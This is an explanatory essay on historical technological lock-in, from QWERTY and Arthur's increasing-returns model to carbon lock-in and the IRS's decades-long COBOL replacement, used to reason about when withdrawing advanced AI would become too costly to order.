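# Historical technological lock-in as a guide to AI rollback thresholds

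## What does it mean for withdrawal to stop being a live option?

Technological lock-in is a state in which users stay with a technology because leaving would be too expensive or disruptive, even if a better one exists. The QWERTY keyboard is the textbook example, though economists still argue over whether other layouts are any better. With AI, the worry is that companies and governments may keep the means to turn advanced systems off, but depend on them so much that nobody will give the order. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, liken AI in that position to a power grid, which no country can shut off without immense losses. Such dependence could develop even with a perfectly obedient system, so it is a separate worry from how to design AI agents that shut down on request, the "shutdown problem" that Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

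Societies have had to decide whether to withdraw from other technologies. Some tried and stalled, while others succeeded despite depending heavily on the technology. Comparing these cases requires a few definitions and a common measure.

### Three senses of "cannot"

An official who says "we cannot withdraw it" may mean that no available action would take the technology out of use. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. In a milder version of this obstacle, people can stop a process, but only slowly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that an abrupt halt in a chemical plant can cause the release the operators wanted to prevent.

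In other cases the means to withdraw a system exist, but nobody has the authority to use them. Perez, a law professor, surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. No American instrument written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system already in operation. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems, but it leaves open who may order a suspension and on what evidence.

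Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, no stop occurred. Where a stop had been possible but never came, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for deepfakes, fraud and other informational, economic or societal harms. It was mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems (those that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement). Because these incidents concern particular systems doing visible damage, they are weak evidence about an attempt to give up advanced AI as a whole, where people might have both the authority and the technique to stop and still not give the order.

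In the third sense of "cannot", someone has the legal authority and physical means to withdraw the technology but may not do so because they judge the consequences unacceptable. Perez quotes the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who says that shutting down AI agents may be "costly or impractical" in high-stakes settings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organization that keeps both legal authority and physical access but still finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper's argument is conceptual and offers no data, but it identifies what would make intervention easier: independent fallback systems, people who still have the skills, and a tested transition procedure.

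Most historical lock-in comes from unacceptable cost. Nothing in physics or law keeps a bank from retiring its programs in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, or a network operator from abandoning IPv4, the internet's older addressing system. A government can likewise let a very large bank fail. In each case, withdrawal was possible, but the people responsible judged it too costly. This matters for policy because a legislature can fix a lack of authority by passing a statute, while developing missing alternatives takes money and time. Preparation can also lower the cost of withdrawal, and neglect can raise it.

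### The terms, with GPS as an illustration

The Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite network that gives receivers their position and the exact time, is a useful example because economists have estimated what losing it would cost, though nobody is proposing to give it up.

*Withdrawal*, or *rollback*, means taking a technology out of use after its deployment. It can take two forms. *Supplier substitution* means replacing one maker's product with another of the same kind, as when a phone that loses GPS switches to Galileo, the European equivalent, or a company swaps one AI model for a rival's. *Class withdrawal* means giving up the whole kind, such as all satellite navigation, all nuclear reactors, or all advanced AI models. Supplier substitution can be a minor nuisance even when class withdrawal is close to unthinkable, so easy substitution is not evidence that class withdrawal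 would be easy.

Perez recounts an episode that shows how easily losing one supplier can be confused with losing a whole class of models. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it finished restoring access on July 1. In contesting the order, the company argued that other public models had comparable capability. If so, its customers lost one supplier for a few weeks but could still use models of the same class.

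The *dependence level* is the loss per day if the technology vanished and nothing took its place. A GPS outage could cost the United States about $1 billion a day, according to the US Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*. That figure comes from a 2019 study by the research institute RTI International, which considered a 30-day outage in which the Russian, Chinese and European systems also fail, so it describes the loss of satellite navigation as a class. The study also estimated that GPS had brought the country $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s. This total doesn't measure dependence, because a technology can bring large gains over decades and still be easy to do without for a month if the old methods are at hand.

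Those old methods are a *fallback*, meaning an older or parallel method that can immediately take over part of the function. In *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy*, RTI International treats the damage from an outage as depending partly on how quickly industries could revert to pre-GPS technology. To the extent that the $1 billion figure already allows for such reversion, it understates the dependence level as defined here, which assumes no fallback.

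*Replacement time* is how long it takes to restore the lost function by other means. *Tolerable interruption* is how long the function can be missing before the harm becomes unacceptable, and it can vary with the time of year. RTI International warns that losses from a satellite outage could exceed $1 billion a day in planting season, when farmers use precision techniques to raise yields. A farmer who can manage without satellites in January may lose part of a year's crop if they fail for two weeks in spring.

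*Path dependence* means that earlier choices narrow later options or bias the choice among them. Economists have formal theories of how it can lead to lock-in. Much of the bias comes from the *installed base*, the users and equipment already committed to a technology. The *rollback threshold* is the point beyond which decision-makers will no longer accept the consequences of withdrawal.

### A yardstick for the cost of leaving

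In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of the social control of technology, worked out parts of a measure of whether withdrawal is still a live option. He is best known for the dilemma that a society can steer a technology early on, before it knows enough about the harms to justify doing so, but by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that later writers constantly cite this dilemma but neglect the rest of his analysis, including two quantities relevant to withdrawal. These are "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken, and response time. Collingridge expected both to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialized infrastructure.

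Cost and time together suggest a simple yardstick. It is a home-made tool for comparing cases and has no standing in the literature:

**cost of withdrawal = dependence level × share not covered by a fallback × replacement time**

Withdrawal is worthwhile if continued use is expected to do more harm than withdrawal would.

Suppose a function is worth $100 million a day, a fallback can immediately cover 60% of that value, and a full replacement takes 90 days. Withdrawal would leave $40 million a day uncovered for those 90 days, for a total cost of $3.6 billion.

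| Case | Dependence level (per day) | Fallback covers | Replacement time | Cost of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100 million | 60% | 90 days | $3.6 billion |
| Twice the dependence | $200 million | 60% | 90 days | $7.2 billion |
| No fallback | $100 million | 0% | 90 days | $9.0 billion |
| Better fallback | $100 million | 80% | 90 days | $1.8 billion |
| Quick replacement | $100 million | 60% | 30 days | $1.2 billion |
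| Slow replacement | $100 million | 60% | 3 years | $43.8 billion |

Doubling either dependence or replacement time doubles the cost of withdrawal. The cost is also proportional to the share the fallback leaves uncovered, so the same increase in coverage cuts the cost by a larger fraction when coverage is already high. Raising coverage from zero to 20% cuts the cost by a fifth, while raising it from 60% to 80% cuts it by half. An organization that lets its fallback slip from 95% to 90% doubles its cost of withdrawal, from $450 million to $900 million in this example, and may well not notice until it tries to withdraw.

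The dependence level for a given function is largely determined by the economy around it. Preparation can do more to improve fallbacks and shorten replacement times, but it costs money. In its contingency planning guide for federal computer systems, NIST, the US standards agency, weighs the cost of a disruption, which rises the longer it lasts, against the cost of standby equipment, which rises with the speed of recovery. A mirrored system that takes over at once costs far more to maintain than a set of backup tapes. For GPS, RTI International judged that the losses from a prolonged outage would far outweigh the cost of building a backup.

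Advance notice also lowers the cost of withdrawal, because only the replacement time after the switch-off counts. Suppose a government announces the withdrawal 60 days ahead and work on the replacement starts immediately. Only 30 days are then left uncovered, and the cost drops from $3.6 billion to $1.2 billion. An emergency stop can therefore cost several times as much as an orderly phase-out of the same technology. Each day of notice saves $40 million but adds a day of exposure to whatever made withdrawal attractive, so notice is worth giving only if continued use does less than $40 million of harm a day.

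The yardstick excludes the expense of building the replacement. It also rests on the assumption that the replacement will eventually work as well as the original, which is doubtful for class withdrawal. If the replacement only ever restores 95% of the function, the example also has a permanent loss of $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year.

### Why no share of users marks the threshold

The yardstick does not support defining lock-in by a level of adoption, such as half of all firms using a technology. Imagine two technologies, each used by 70% of firms and worth $100 million a day. One has a fallback that covers 95% of its function and takes ten days to replace, so leaving it costs $50 million. The other has no fallback and takes three years to replace, so leaving it costs about $110 billion, more than two thousand times as much at the same level of adoption.

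Knowing the full cost of withdrawal would not be enough to set the threshold, because the threshold also depends on the harm expected from keeping the technology. With the same users, fallback and replacement time, a withdrawal that costs $3.6 billion is worthwhile if the expected harm is $10 billion but not if it is $1 billion. Where the feared harm is a rare disaster, the decision can depend on a probability that nobody knows well. If the disaster would cause a loss of $1 trillion, withdrawal in this example breaks even at a 0.36% chance of disaster. Two officials who agree on every fact about dependence could still disagree about whether the technology is past its threshold if one puts that chance at 1% and the other at 0.1%.

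The threshold also depends on whose losses a government counts. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the difficulty of late control to the constituencies that have grown up around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. These groups would bear much of the loss from withdrawal and know who they are, while the people whom continued use would harm may be scattered or not yet identifiable. A government that listens mainly to these constituencies will reach its threshold earlier than a comparison of the total losses from withdrawal and the total harms from continued use would justify. Collingridge's work offers little help here because, as Genus and Stirling note, he never explained how to determine in advance who counts as an affected party.

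### When the damage grows with time

The formula is linear, so the ninetieth day without a function adds the same loss as the first. This sometimes overstates the total, since people improvise and the daily loss shrinks. For essential services it usually understates the total, because stocks run out, unpaid firms stop paying others, and patients who could wait a week cannot wait two months. If the uncovered loss in the example starts at $40 million and rises by $1 million each day, 90 days cost $7.6 billion, more than double the linear figure.

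Beyond some point, adding up daily losses is the wrong measure, so we need a separate concept of tolerable interruption. Regulators and planners already use one. NIST has agencies set a "maximum tolerable downtime" for each process and a "recovery time objective" for the systems behind it. The recovery time must normally be shorter than the maximum downtime. The limit for the US government's essential functions is 12 hours.

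British banks and insurers have to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) defines this as the maximum tolerable level of disruption and requires every tolerance to include a length of time. A firm can find the limit by judging the damage from an outage of a given length, then considering longer outages until any further disruption would threaten the firm's soundness or, for some firms, the stability of the UK financial system. The regulator gives five days as an example. Firms must set the limit without considering the cause or probability of the disruption. The exercise is therefore also useful for assessing deliberate withdrawal, because customers who cannot make payments are in much the same trouble whether the system failed or somebody turned it off.

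The Prudential Regulation Authority also allows a tolerance that combines time with volume, such as a minimum percentage of normal capacity over a set period, and this form fits withdrawal best. Suppose the function in the worked example is a payment service that can be unavailable for at most five days. A 90-day replacement exceeds that limit by 85 days, so the outcome depends on the fallback. If the economy can function for three months on 60% of normal payments, with queues and delays, then $3.6 billion is a fair first estimate of the cost. If it needs 80% to keep solvent firms from failing, a sudden withdrawal would cause those failures long before the replacement is ready, and the $3.6 billion estimate would no longer apply.

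## Why do technologies become locked in, and does the theory predict a threshold?

The yardstick estimates what withdrawal would cost at a given moment, but it doesn't explain how the cost got so high or whether there is an identifiable point after which people stop leaving a technology. Economists have worked on both problems since the 1980s, mostly by studying increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more worthwhile to each user as more people adopt it. Sometimes this happens because users connect to each other. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it. In other cases, engineers learn from early use and build better versions.

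### A race between two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in a journal as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, each when their old equipment wears out. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each picks whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and keeps it for good.

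Consider someone who prefers B. Before anyone has adopted either technology, A is worth *a* to this person and B is worth *b*, which is larger. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds *s* to its value. If *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of earlier adopters, this person will choose A anyway when:

**a + s × nA > b + s × nB**

Rearranging the terms gives the condition for switching:

**nA − nB > (b − a) / s**

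The left side is A's lead. If the preference for B is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5, the critical lead is 10 / 0.5 = 20.

| A's lead | Value of the lead | A's net advantage to someone who prefers B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | B |
| 10 | 5 | −5 | B |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | Either |
| 21 | 10.5 | 0.5 | A |
| 121 | 60.5 | 50.5 | A |

While A's lead is 20 or less, a chance run of people who prefer B can still erase it. Once the lead passes 20, even people who prefer B choose A, so every arrival adds one to the lead and the order of arrival no longer matters. Mathematicians call such a point an absorbing barrier. B has a matching barrier, where its lead is large enough that people who prefer A choose B.

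If both groups have equally strong preferences, each technology has an even chance of winning, and lock-in takes 400 to 450 adopters on average. Halving the strength of preference from 10 to 5 halves the critical lead and cuts the average number of adopters before lock-in to about a quarter. Markets can therefore lock in very early when preferences are weak and a technology becomes much more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps before anyone has learned which technology is better.

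The market never returns by itself, but a government could force it back with a subsidy. When A leads by 21 adopters, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would win back a customer who prefers B. A hundred adopters later, the same customer would need more than 50.5. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to the losing technology would achieve nothing, while a large enough one could move the whole market to it.

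The result also depends on returns continuing to rise as adoption grows. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because developers use the best dam sites first. With diminishing returns, the technology that has fallen behind becomes the more attractive one, so the two share the market. They may also share it if the gains from additional adopters eventually level off.

### Was the QWERTY keyboard a mistake?

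In Arthur's model, the better technology can lose because early adopters ignore how their choice affects later adopters. How often this happens in real markets is an empirical question, which economists have debated mainly using the example of the typewriter keyboard.

The economic historian Paul David started the argument about lock-in with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In the early 1870s the inventor Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington began producing the machine. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were already selling designs that avoided jamming in other ways. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers used Remington's layout from the beginning.

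David identified three conditions that turned this small lead into lock-in. First, machines and skills depended on each other, so offices gained from buying the keyboard most typists knew, and typists from learning the one most offices had. Second, the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread. Third, retraining typists was expensive, whereas manufacturers could easily change the keys on their machines. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too. David judged that the industry had standardized too early on "the wrong system".

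His evidence that it was wrong came largely from a layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented in the 1930s. In experiments in the 1940s, the US Navy reportedly found that typists who switched to it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, tracked down a copy of the Navy report held by a pro-Dvorak organization. They published their findings in 1990 and retold them in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak layout, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours. Another 18 typists received more training on QWERTY and improved by only 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first and last test scores, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of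 the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and by one later account he ran the experiment himself.

A trial for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s found the opposite. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training on the Dvorak layout, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who continued on QWERTY. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. At that rate, a typist would need about 4,000 hours of typing, or two years of full-time work, to make up the time spent retraining.

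These groups are too small to settle a difference of a few percent, and their members already knew QWERTY, so the results don't show which layout is better for a beginner. But they make the ten-day payback very hard to believe. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that few people changed layout even after computers made reprogramming a keyboard almost free. That is weaker evidence against David, because his argument rested on the cost of retraining typists, which computers did not remove.

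QWERTY's origin looks less accidental than it once did. Galbraith and Kay (2025) describe a test in *Hidden in Plain Sight* using Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. On the early machine, the QWERTY layout used neighboring typebars in succession, the main cause of jams, only 146 times in 145,000 words. The Dvorak layout would have done so 2,358 times. So QWERTY was a good solution to a problem that later disappeared. Arthur had already suggested in 1983 that lock-in most often happens this way in practice: people adopt a technology for sound reasons, conditions change, and by then too much else has adapted to the technology. His other examples included the programming language FORTRAN and Britain's narrow railways.

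### Which kinds of lock-in are errors?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that writers often confuse. First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects, with no loss to anyone. Second-degree path dependence means that people come to regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. Third-degree path dependence means that people made or kept an inferior choice even though a better one was known and achievable. Only the third is a remediable error, and they thought it rare.

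Their reason was that somebody could usually profit from correcting the error. They took an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter would get 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B would produce more in total once more than fifty people had adopted it. An owner of B who expected 100 adopters could afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting the early ones, while an owner of A could afford only 1,450. They also cited Sony's Betamax video recorder, which had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines, which could record for longer, overtook it within months of their launch in 1977. In terms of Arthur's model, Betamax's lead was still too small to outweigh buyers' preference for VHS.

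Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. Hossain and Morgan ran market experiments in 2009 and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that some of this reasoning was circular. If QWERTY is judged good enough because firms have not replaced it, then markets by definition cannot fail. He also asked why those who suspected a failure should have to prove it was large when their critics did not have to prove it was small. Both objections seem fair, but David still lacks a measured example of a large loss.

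The critics' argument concerns losses to users, which is its more important weakness when applied to withdrawal. The owner of a better keyboard can charge typists for the improvement, but nobody can easily charge the future victims of a dangerous technology for removing it, so the profit motive gives much less protection when the harm falls on outsiders. A society may also badly want to leave a technology whose dangers nobody could have foreseen. Under the economists' definitions, this is second-degree path dependence, which involves no error, but leaving is just as hard.

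### Why nobody wants to switch first

Adopters in Arthur's model never switch, so it cannot explain why existing users stay with a technology when they all agree that a better one is available. Farrell and Saloner (1986) explain this in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. When users can move to a new standard only gradually, those who move first bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. This can cause "excess inertia", in which a worthwhile move stalls.

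Suppose 100 firms each earn $100,000 a year from an old standard and would each earn $120,000 if they all used a new one. A firm that moves alone earns only $60,000 a year until the others follow. If they take three years, the first firm loses $120,000 and needs another six years to recover it from the extra $20,000 a year. The last firm to move loses almost nothing. Each firm therefore has good reason to wait, and if they all do, the old standard stays in place. The shift from IPv4 to its successor, IPv6, has been slow for this reason.

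This kind of lock-in can end suddenly if a regulator sets a common date for switching, or if the new standard is compatible with the old. Farrell and Klemperer argue in *Coordination and Lock-In* that public policy should favor compatibility, partly because firms with a large installed base often profit from incompatibility and probably choose it too often.

Farrell and Saloner also described the opposite failure, "excess momentum". Users who stay with the old standard can be stranded as others leave, and those leaving have no reason to take that loss into account. Anyone planning a withdrawal has to consider both effects. A common date solves the problem of who goes first, but it leaves more users unprepared when it arrives.

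### Carbon lock-in

The installed base for fossil fuels includes laws and public bodies as well as equipment. In *Understanding Carbon lock-in*, Unruh argued that industrial economies became locked into these fuels because their technologies and institutions developed together, in what he called a techno-institutional complex. Cars need roads, fuel stations and mechanics. Drivers and road builders then press for more roads, and ministries acquire budgets and staff for building them. Unruh observed that governments frequently make the resulting market failures worse through subsidies and institutional policy.

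In Arthur's model, each new adopter makes a technology more useful. Unruh adds that adopters also make it better protected, so its position can strengthen even after further adoption brings no more technical gains. *Path dependence in energy systems and economic development* lists behavior as a source of lock-in, alongside technology, infrastructure and institutions. It advises governments to be most careful while a country is still industrializing, because its energy system is not yet fully locked in.

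Carbon lock-in is closer to class withdrawal than the keyboard dispute is, because climate policy aims to give up a whole kind of fuel. But other technologies would still provide electricity and transport, and much of the difficulty is how long they take to build.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedies

Advice to act early faces Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. Arthur described a similar problem in economics. He advised governments with a clear favorite to support it from the start, but acknowledged that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to determine and that exploring many alternatives is expensive.

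Collingridge proposed making mistakes easier to correct rather than relying on better forecasting. He regarded these as decisions made in ignorance, where people cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He argued that a society should prefer decisions whose errors it can detect quickly and reverse cheaply, and systems it can control while they are running. It should also keep other options open and favor choices that do limited damage if they turn out to be wrong. In practice this means avoiding the long lead times, large units and specialized infrastructure that he blamed for making control expensive.

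Suppose a flexible design costs $1 billion more than a rigid one but would save $35 billion if the country had to abandon the technology. The extra cost is justified if the chance of abandonment is above about 3%. Collingridge would have denied that anyone could know that chance. But the example shows why he still favored flexibility, since even a small chance of a serious mistake can justify the expense.

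Staying flexible also means losing some of the benefit that makes a technology attractive. In the example from Arthur's model, 200 earlier adopters add 100 to a technology's value for the next adopter if they all chose it, but only 50 to each of two technologies if they split evenly. Keeping a rival in use can therefore reduce the value to that adopter by up to 50, and individual buyers have little reason to accept that loss. For class withdrawal, the rival must also be a different kind of technology, because a second reactor design doesn't help a country that decides to give up nuclear power.

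### What kind of threshold this is

Arthur's model contains an unusually precise threshold, the point at which newcomers stop choosing the rival technology. This is different from the point at which a society can no longer do without the technology. A market could lock in after a few hundred purchases, when giving up the product altogether would still do little harm. Conversely, a market split evenly between two suppliers is not locked in by Arthur's definition, even if the whole economy would stop without the kind of product they both sell.

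Arthur's model also requires every adopter to take either A or B, because he assumed that an adopter "cannot afford to be without working machinery." To see how much this matters, suppose that someone who prefers B values A at 20 and B at 30, plus 0.5 for each earlier adopter of that technology. With 100 users of A and 50 of B, A is worth 70 to this person and B is worth 55. They would lose 15 by moving from A to B and 70 by having neither.

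A crude extension of the model gives a threshold for giving up A with no successor. If the technology does harm worth 60 per user, withdrawal is worthwhile until A has 80 users, when its value to each of them reaches 60. If the harm is worth 90, the limit rises to 140 users. The threshold still depends on the gain per adopter, but the estimate of harm replaces A's lead over B. Setting it therefore requires the kind of judgment that the yardstick calls for, which cannot be derived from Arthur's formula.

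Adoption may not always encourage further adoption. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, includes path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms likely to shape the spread of AI, but also includes public mobilization and resistance. He criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Organized opposition could, for example, lower the value of a technology as it spreads, in which case Arthur's barrier might not hold.

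Even for a straightforward rivalry, researchers rarely measure the two quantities in the formula. Economists have argued over QWERTY for decades and still disagree about whether the alternative is better at all, so they have no agreed value for *b* − *a*. The gain per adopter, *s*, is even harder to measure, because it probably changes as a technology spreads. David thought modeling what would have happened on another path was a formidable task. He preferred to look for historical branch points, where several stable outcomes were possible and the participants chose among them without considering the long-run consequences. That method can identify a threshold after a society has crossed it. Records of how quickly older technologies declined are more useful for planning, since they at least provide figures for replacement time.

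## Why are decades-old COBOL systems still running?

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) dates from 1959. Its designers meant it for payrolls, accounts and other record-keeping, so its commands resemble English and it handles sums of money exactly. Banks, insurers and governments built their main systems with it in the 1960s and 1970s, and many of those programs still run on mainframes, the large central computers that process records in bulk. The equipment is often new, and the US Government Accountability Office notes that the Internal Revenue Service regularly updates its version of COBOL. These organizations struggle to replace the programs themselves, which encode decades of laws, products and exceptions.

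### How much depends on COBOL?

The popular figures on COBOL use are poorly supported. A 2017 Reuters graphic is the usual source for claims that COBOL supports 43% of banking systems, 80% of in-person transactions and 95% of cash-machine withdrawals, and that 220 billion lines of it are in use. The line count is close to an estimate of 200 billion that people attribute to the research firm Gartner and date to 1997. In 2022 the software company Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, published a survey-based estimate of roughly 800 billion. Nobody has counted the lines, and new programming can't easily explain a fourfold gap between estimates, because few people now learn the language.

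Even accurate figures of this kind would measure adoption rather than dependence. Auditors, who examine one system at a time, provide better evidence.

### The federal record

In 2019 GAO named the ten federal systems most in need of modernization, not all of them written in COBOL. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing three, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and one had no completion date. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* (2025) reports that the three finished systems belonged to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense.

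GAO mainly recommends better planning, but the ten cases support this only modestly. In 2019 GAO found that two of the ten agencies, Defense and Interior, had complete modernization plans. Defense finished within six years, but Interior did not. Two of the eight agencies without a complete plan also finished.

For its 2025 review, GAO scored 69 systems on 16 attributes, such as age, cost and security risk, and picked 11. It withheld their names to avoid giving attackers a list of targets.

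| Agency | Age in years | Legacy language | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | 2031 |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Partial milestones only |
| Defense | 60 | Yes | No plan |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | No plan |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Partial milestones only |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | September 2026 |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | August 2027 |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | 2030 |
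| Treasury (first system) | 59 | Yes | Partial milestones only |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Yes | Partial milestones only |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | December 2028 |

Both Treasury systems use COBOL and assembly language, an even older style of programming that spells out a processor's individual instructions. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* infers from GAO's descriptions that they are the IRS's file of business tax accounts and the system its staff use to look up taxpayers' records. The IRS first estimated that modernizing the business file would cost $549 million, but an independent assessment in April 2024 put the cost at $1.25 billion.

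GAO chose these systems because they were in bad shape, so three completions out of ten probably understates how often agencies replace old software. But hard cases like these are the relevant ones for lock-in, and the best documented of them is another IRS system.

### Fifteen years of replacing the Individual Master File

The IRS's Individual Master File holds the tax account of every individual taxpayer. It dates from the 1960s and contains some COBOL, but most of the difficulty in replacing it comes from its assembly code. Almost every other IRS system depends on its output, directly or indirectly. In 2009 the IRS abandoned its first attempt to replace the file and immediately began a second, called Customer Account Data Engine 2.

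| Date of plan | Target for replacing the file |
|---|---|
| March 2011 | January 2014 |
| May 2019 | None: the IRS had cut the project back to modernizing parts of the file |
| June 2021 | 2030 |
| January 2023 | Unknown: the IRS had suspended two essential projects |
| September 2024 | Fiscal year 2028 |
| March 2025 | None: the IRS had paused all its modernization programs |

In 2011 the IRS expected to finish its modernization project in less than three years, but ten years later it expected to need another nine. It had planned to spend about $377 million on development. According to GAO, it had spent $1.47 billion by September 2020, and the total was $2 billion by September 2024, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). The money did pay for a modern database of taxpayer records and, since the first phase, daily instead of weekly account updates, which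 speed up refunds.

Funding and management problems caused much of the delay. Budget cuts and a shortage of skilled staff forced the IRS to revise the second phase three times between 2016 and 2017. In 2020 it moved staff to the tax filing season and pandemic work, which it expected to delay the project by seven months. The suspensions described in GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* happened because the agency had reassigned staff to work it considered more urgent.

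The 2025 pause followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The IRS replaced its 23 modernization programs with nine new initiatives and disbanded the office that oversaw the overhaul. In March it put 48 senior technology employees on leave, including 27 who were key managers or experts recruited for the restructuring, according to *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. MeriTalk reported that the technology department lost 31% of its staff over the year. A well-funded project with a stable staff would surely have gone faster, so the elapsed time overstates how long the technical work takes. But a project that lasts more than a decade will go through several budgets and changes of leadership, so such interruptions are a normal part of the time needed to replace a system.

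Work did continue, and a new engine for the file's core calculations has been running in production since mid-2025, according to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. Programmers have also converted several of the processing runs that prepare transactions for it. The plan's objectives for 2026 and 2027 include converting more of these runs but don't set a date for retiring the file. In a May 2026 privacy assessment, the IRS (2026) still described the Individual Master File as a set of programs that update taxpayers' accounts in nightly batches on a mainframe.

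### Why the work is slow

Tax law changes constantly, and for sixty years programmers have written each change into the file's code. No complete description of the result exists outside the code, so part of the modernization is what the IRS calls "logic harvesting", or reading old programs to find out which rules they apply. This work requires knowledge of the old languages and data structures. According to the IRS, new employees are increasingly unfamiliar with them, and the employees who do know them are eligible to retire.

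The file also exchanges data with dozens of other systems, including some at the Census Bureau, the Social Security Administration and the Treasury's payments service. Changing the format of one output can break a program in another agency. Improving the services around the file while leaving it alone is also difficult. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024) quotes John Koskinen, a former head of the IRS, as saying that modernizing "without changing the master file turns out to be very difficult."

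The IRS has to do all this while it continues to process returns. It avoids major changes during the filing season, when most returns arrive, so if the new system isn't ready by one safe date for the switch, the next may be months away. In the meantime, Congress passes more tax changes, which programmers must add to both the old code and the new.

### Matching the old system's answers

In April 2016 the IRS set out to build the new engine by rewriting the two most complex programs in the file in Java, a widely used modern language. To pass testing, the new programs had to produce the same results as the old ones when given the same data, according to TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024).

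The testers sorted mismatches into three groups. Some were errors in the new Java code. Others came from faulty logic or inconsistent data in the old file, which the new programs had exposed. The rest were differences the IRS could accept after checking that they did no harm in downstream systems. Somebody therefore had to decide which system was right in each case, which takes knowledge of tax rules as well as programming.

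Speed was a simpler problem. The new engine had to finish a run within three hours, but in October 2023 it was taking 4.6 hours. Doubling the number of mainframe partitions (separate sections of the machine) it ran on brought the time under the limit.

The IRS had wanted 38 processing cycles without a defect before running the old and new engines side by side for eight months. By September 2023 the team knew it would miss that standard. In November the chief information officer agreed to start the parallel run on time and fix defects along the way, to keep the launch date of January 2025. On that schedule, the new engine's first season in live use would be a peak filing season. The IRS had to keep the old programs ready in case the new engine failed.

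The IRS waited until after the 2025 filing season to put the engine into use, about nine years after the project began. The IRS had estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million, according to the inspector general's report cited in Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024).

### Two banks that switched

Commonwealth Bank of Australia did finish replacing its core banking system, which keeps customers' accounts and balances, but the job took five years and cost more than A$1 billion. When the bank announced the project in 2008, it expected to take four years and spend A$580 million. It moved its accounts in stages, starting with term deposits, so that staff could correct problems before moving the everyday accounts.

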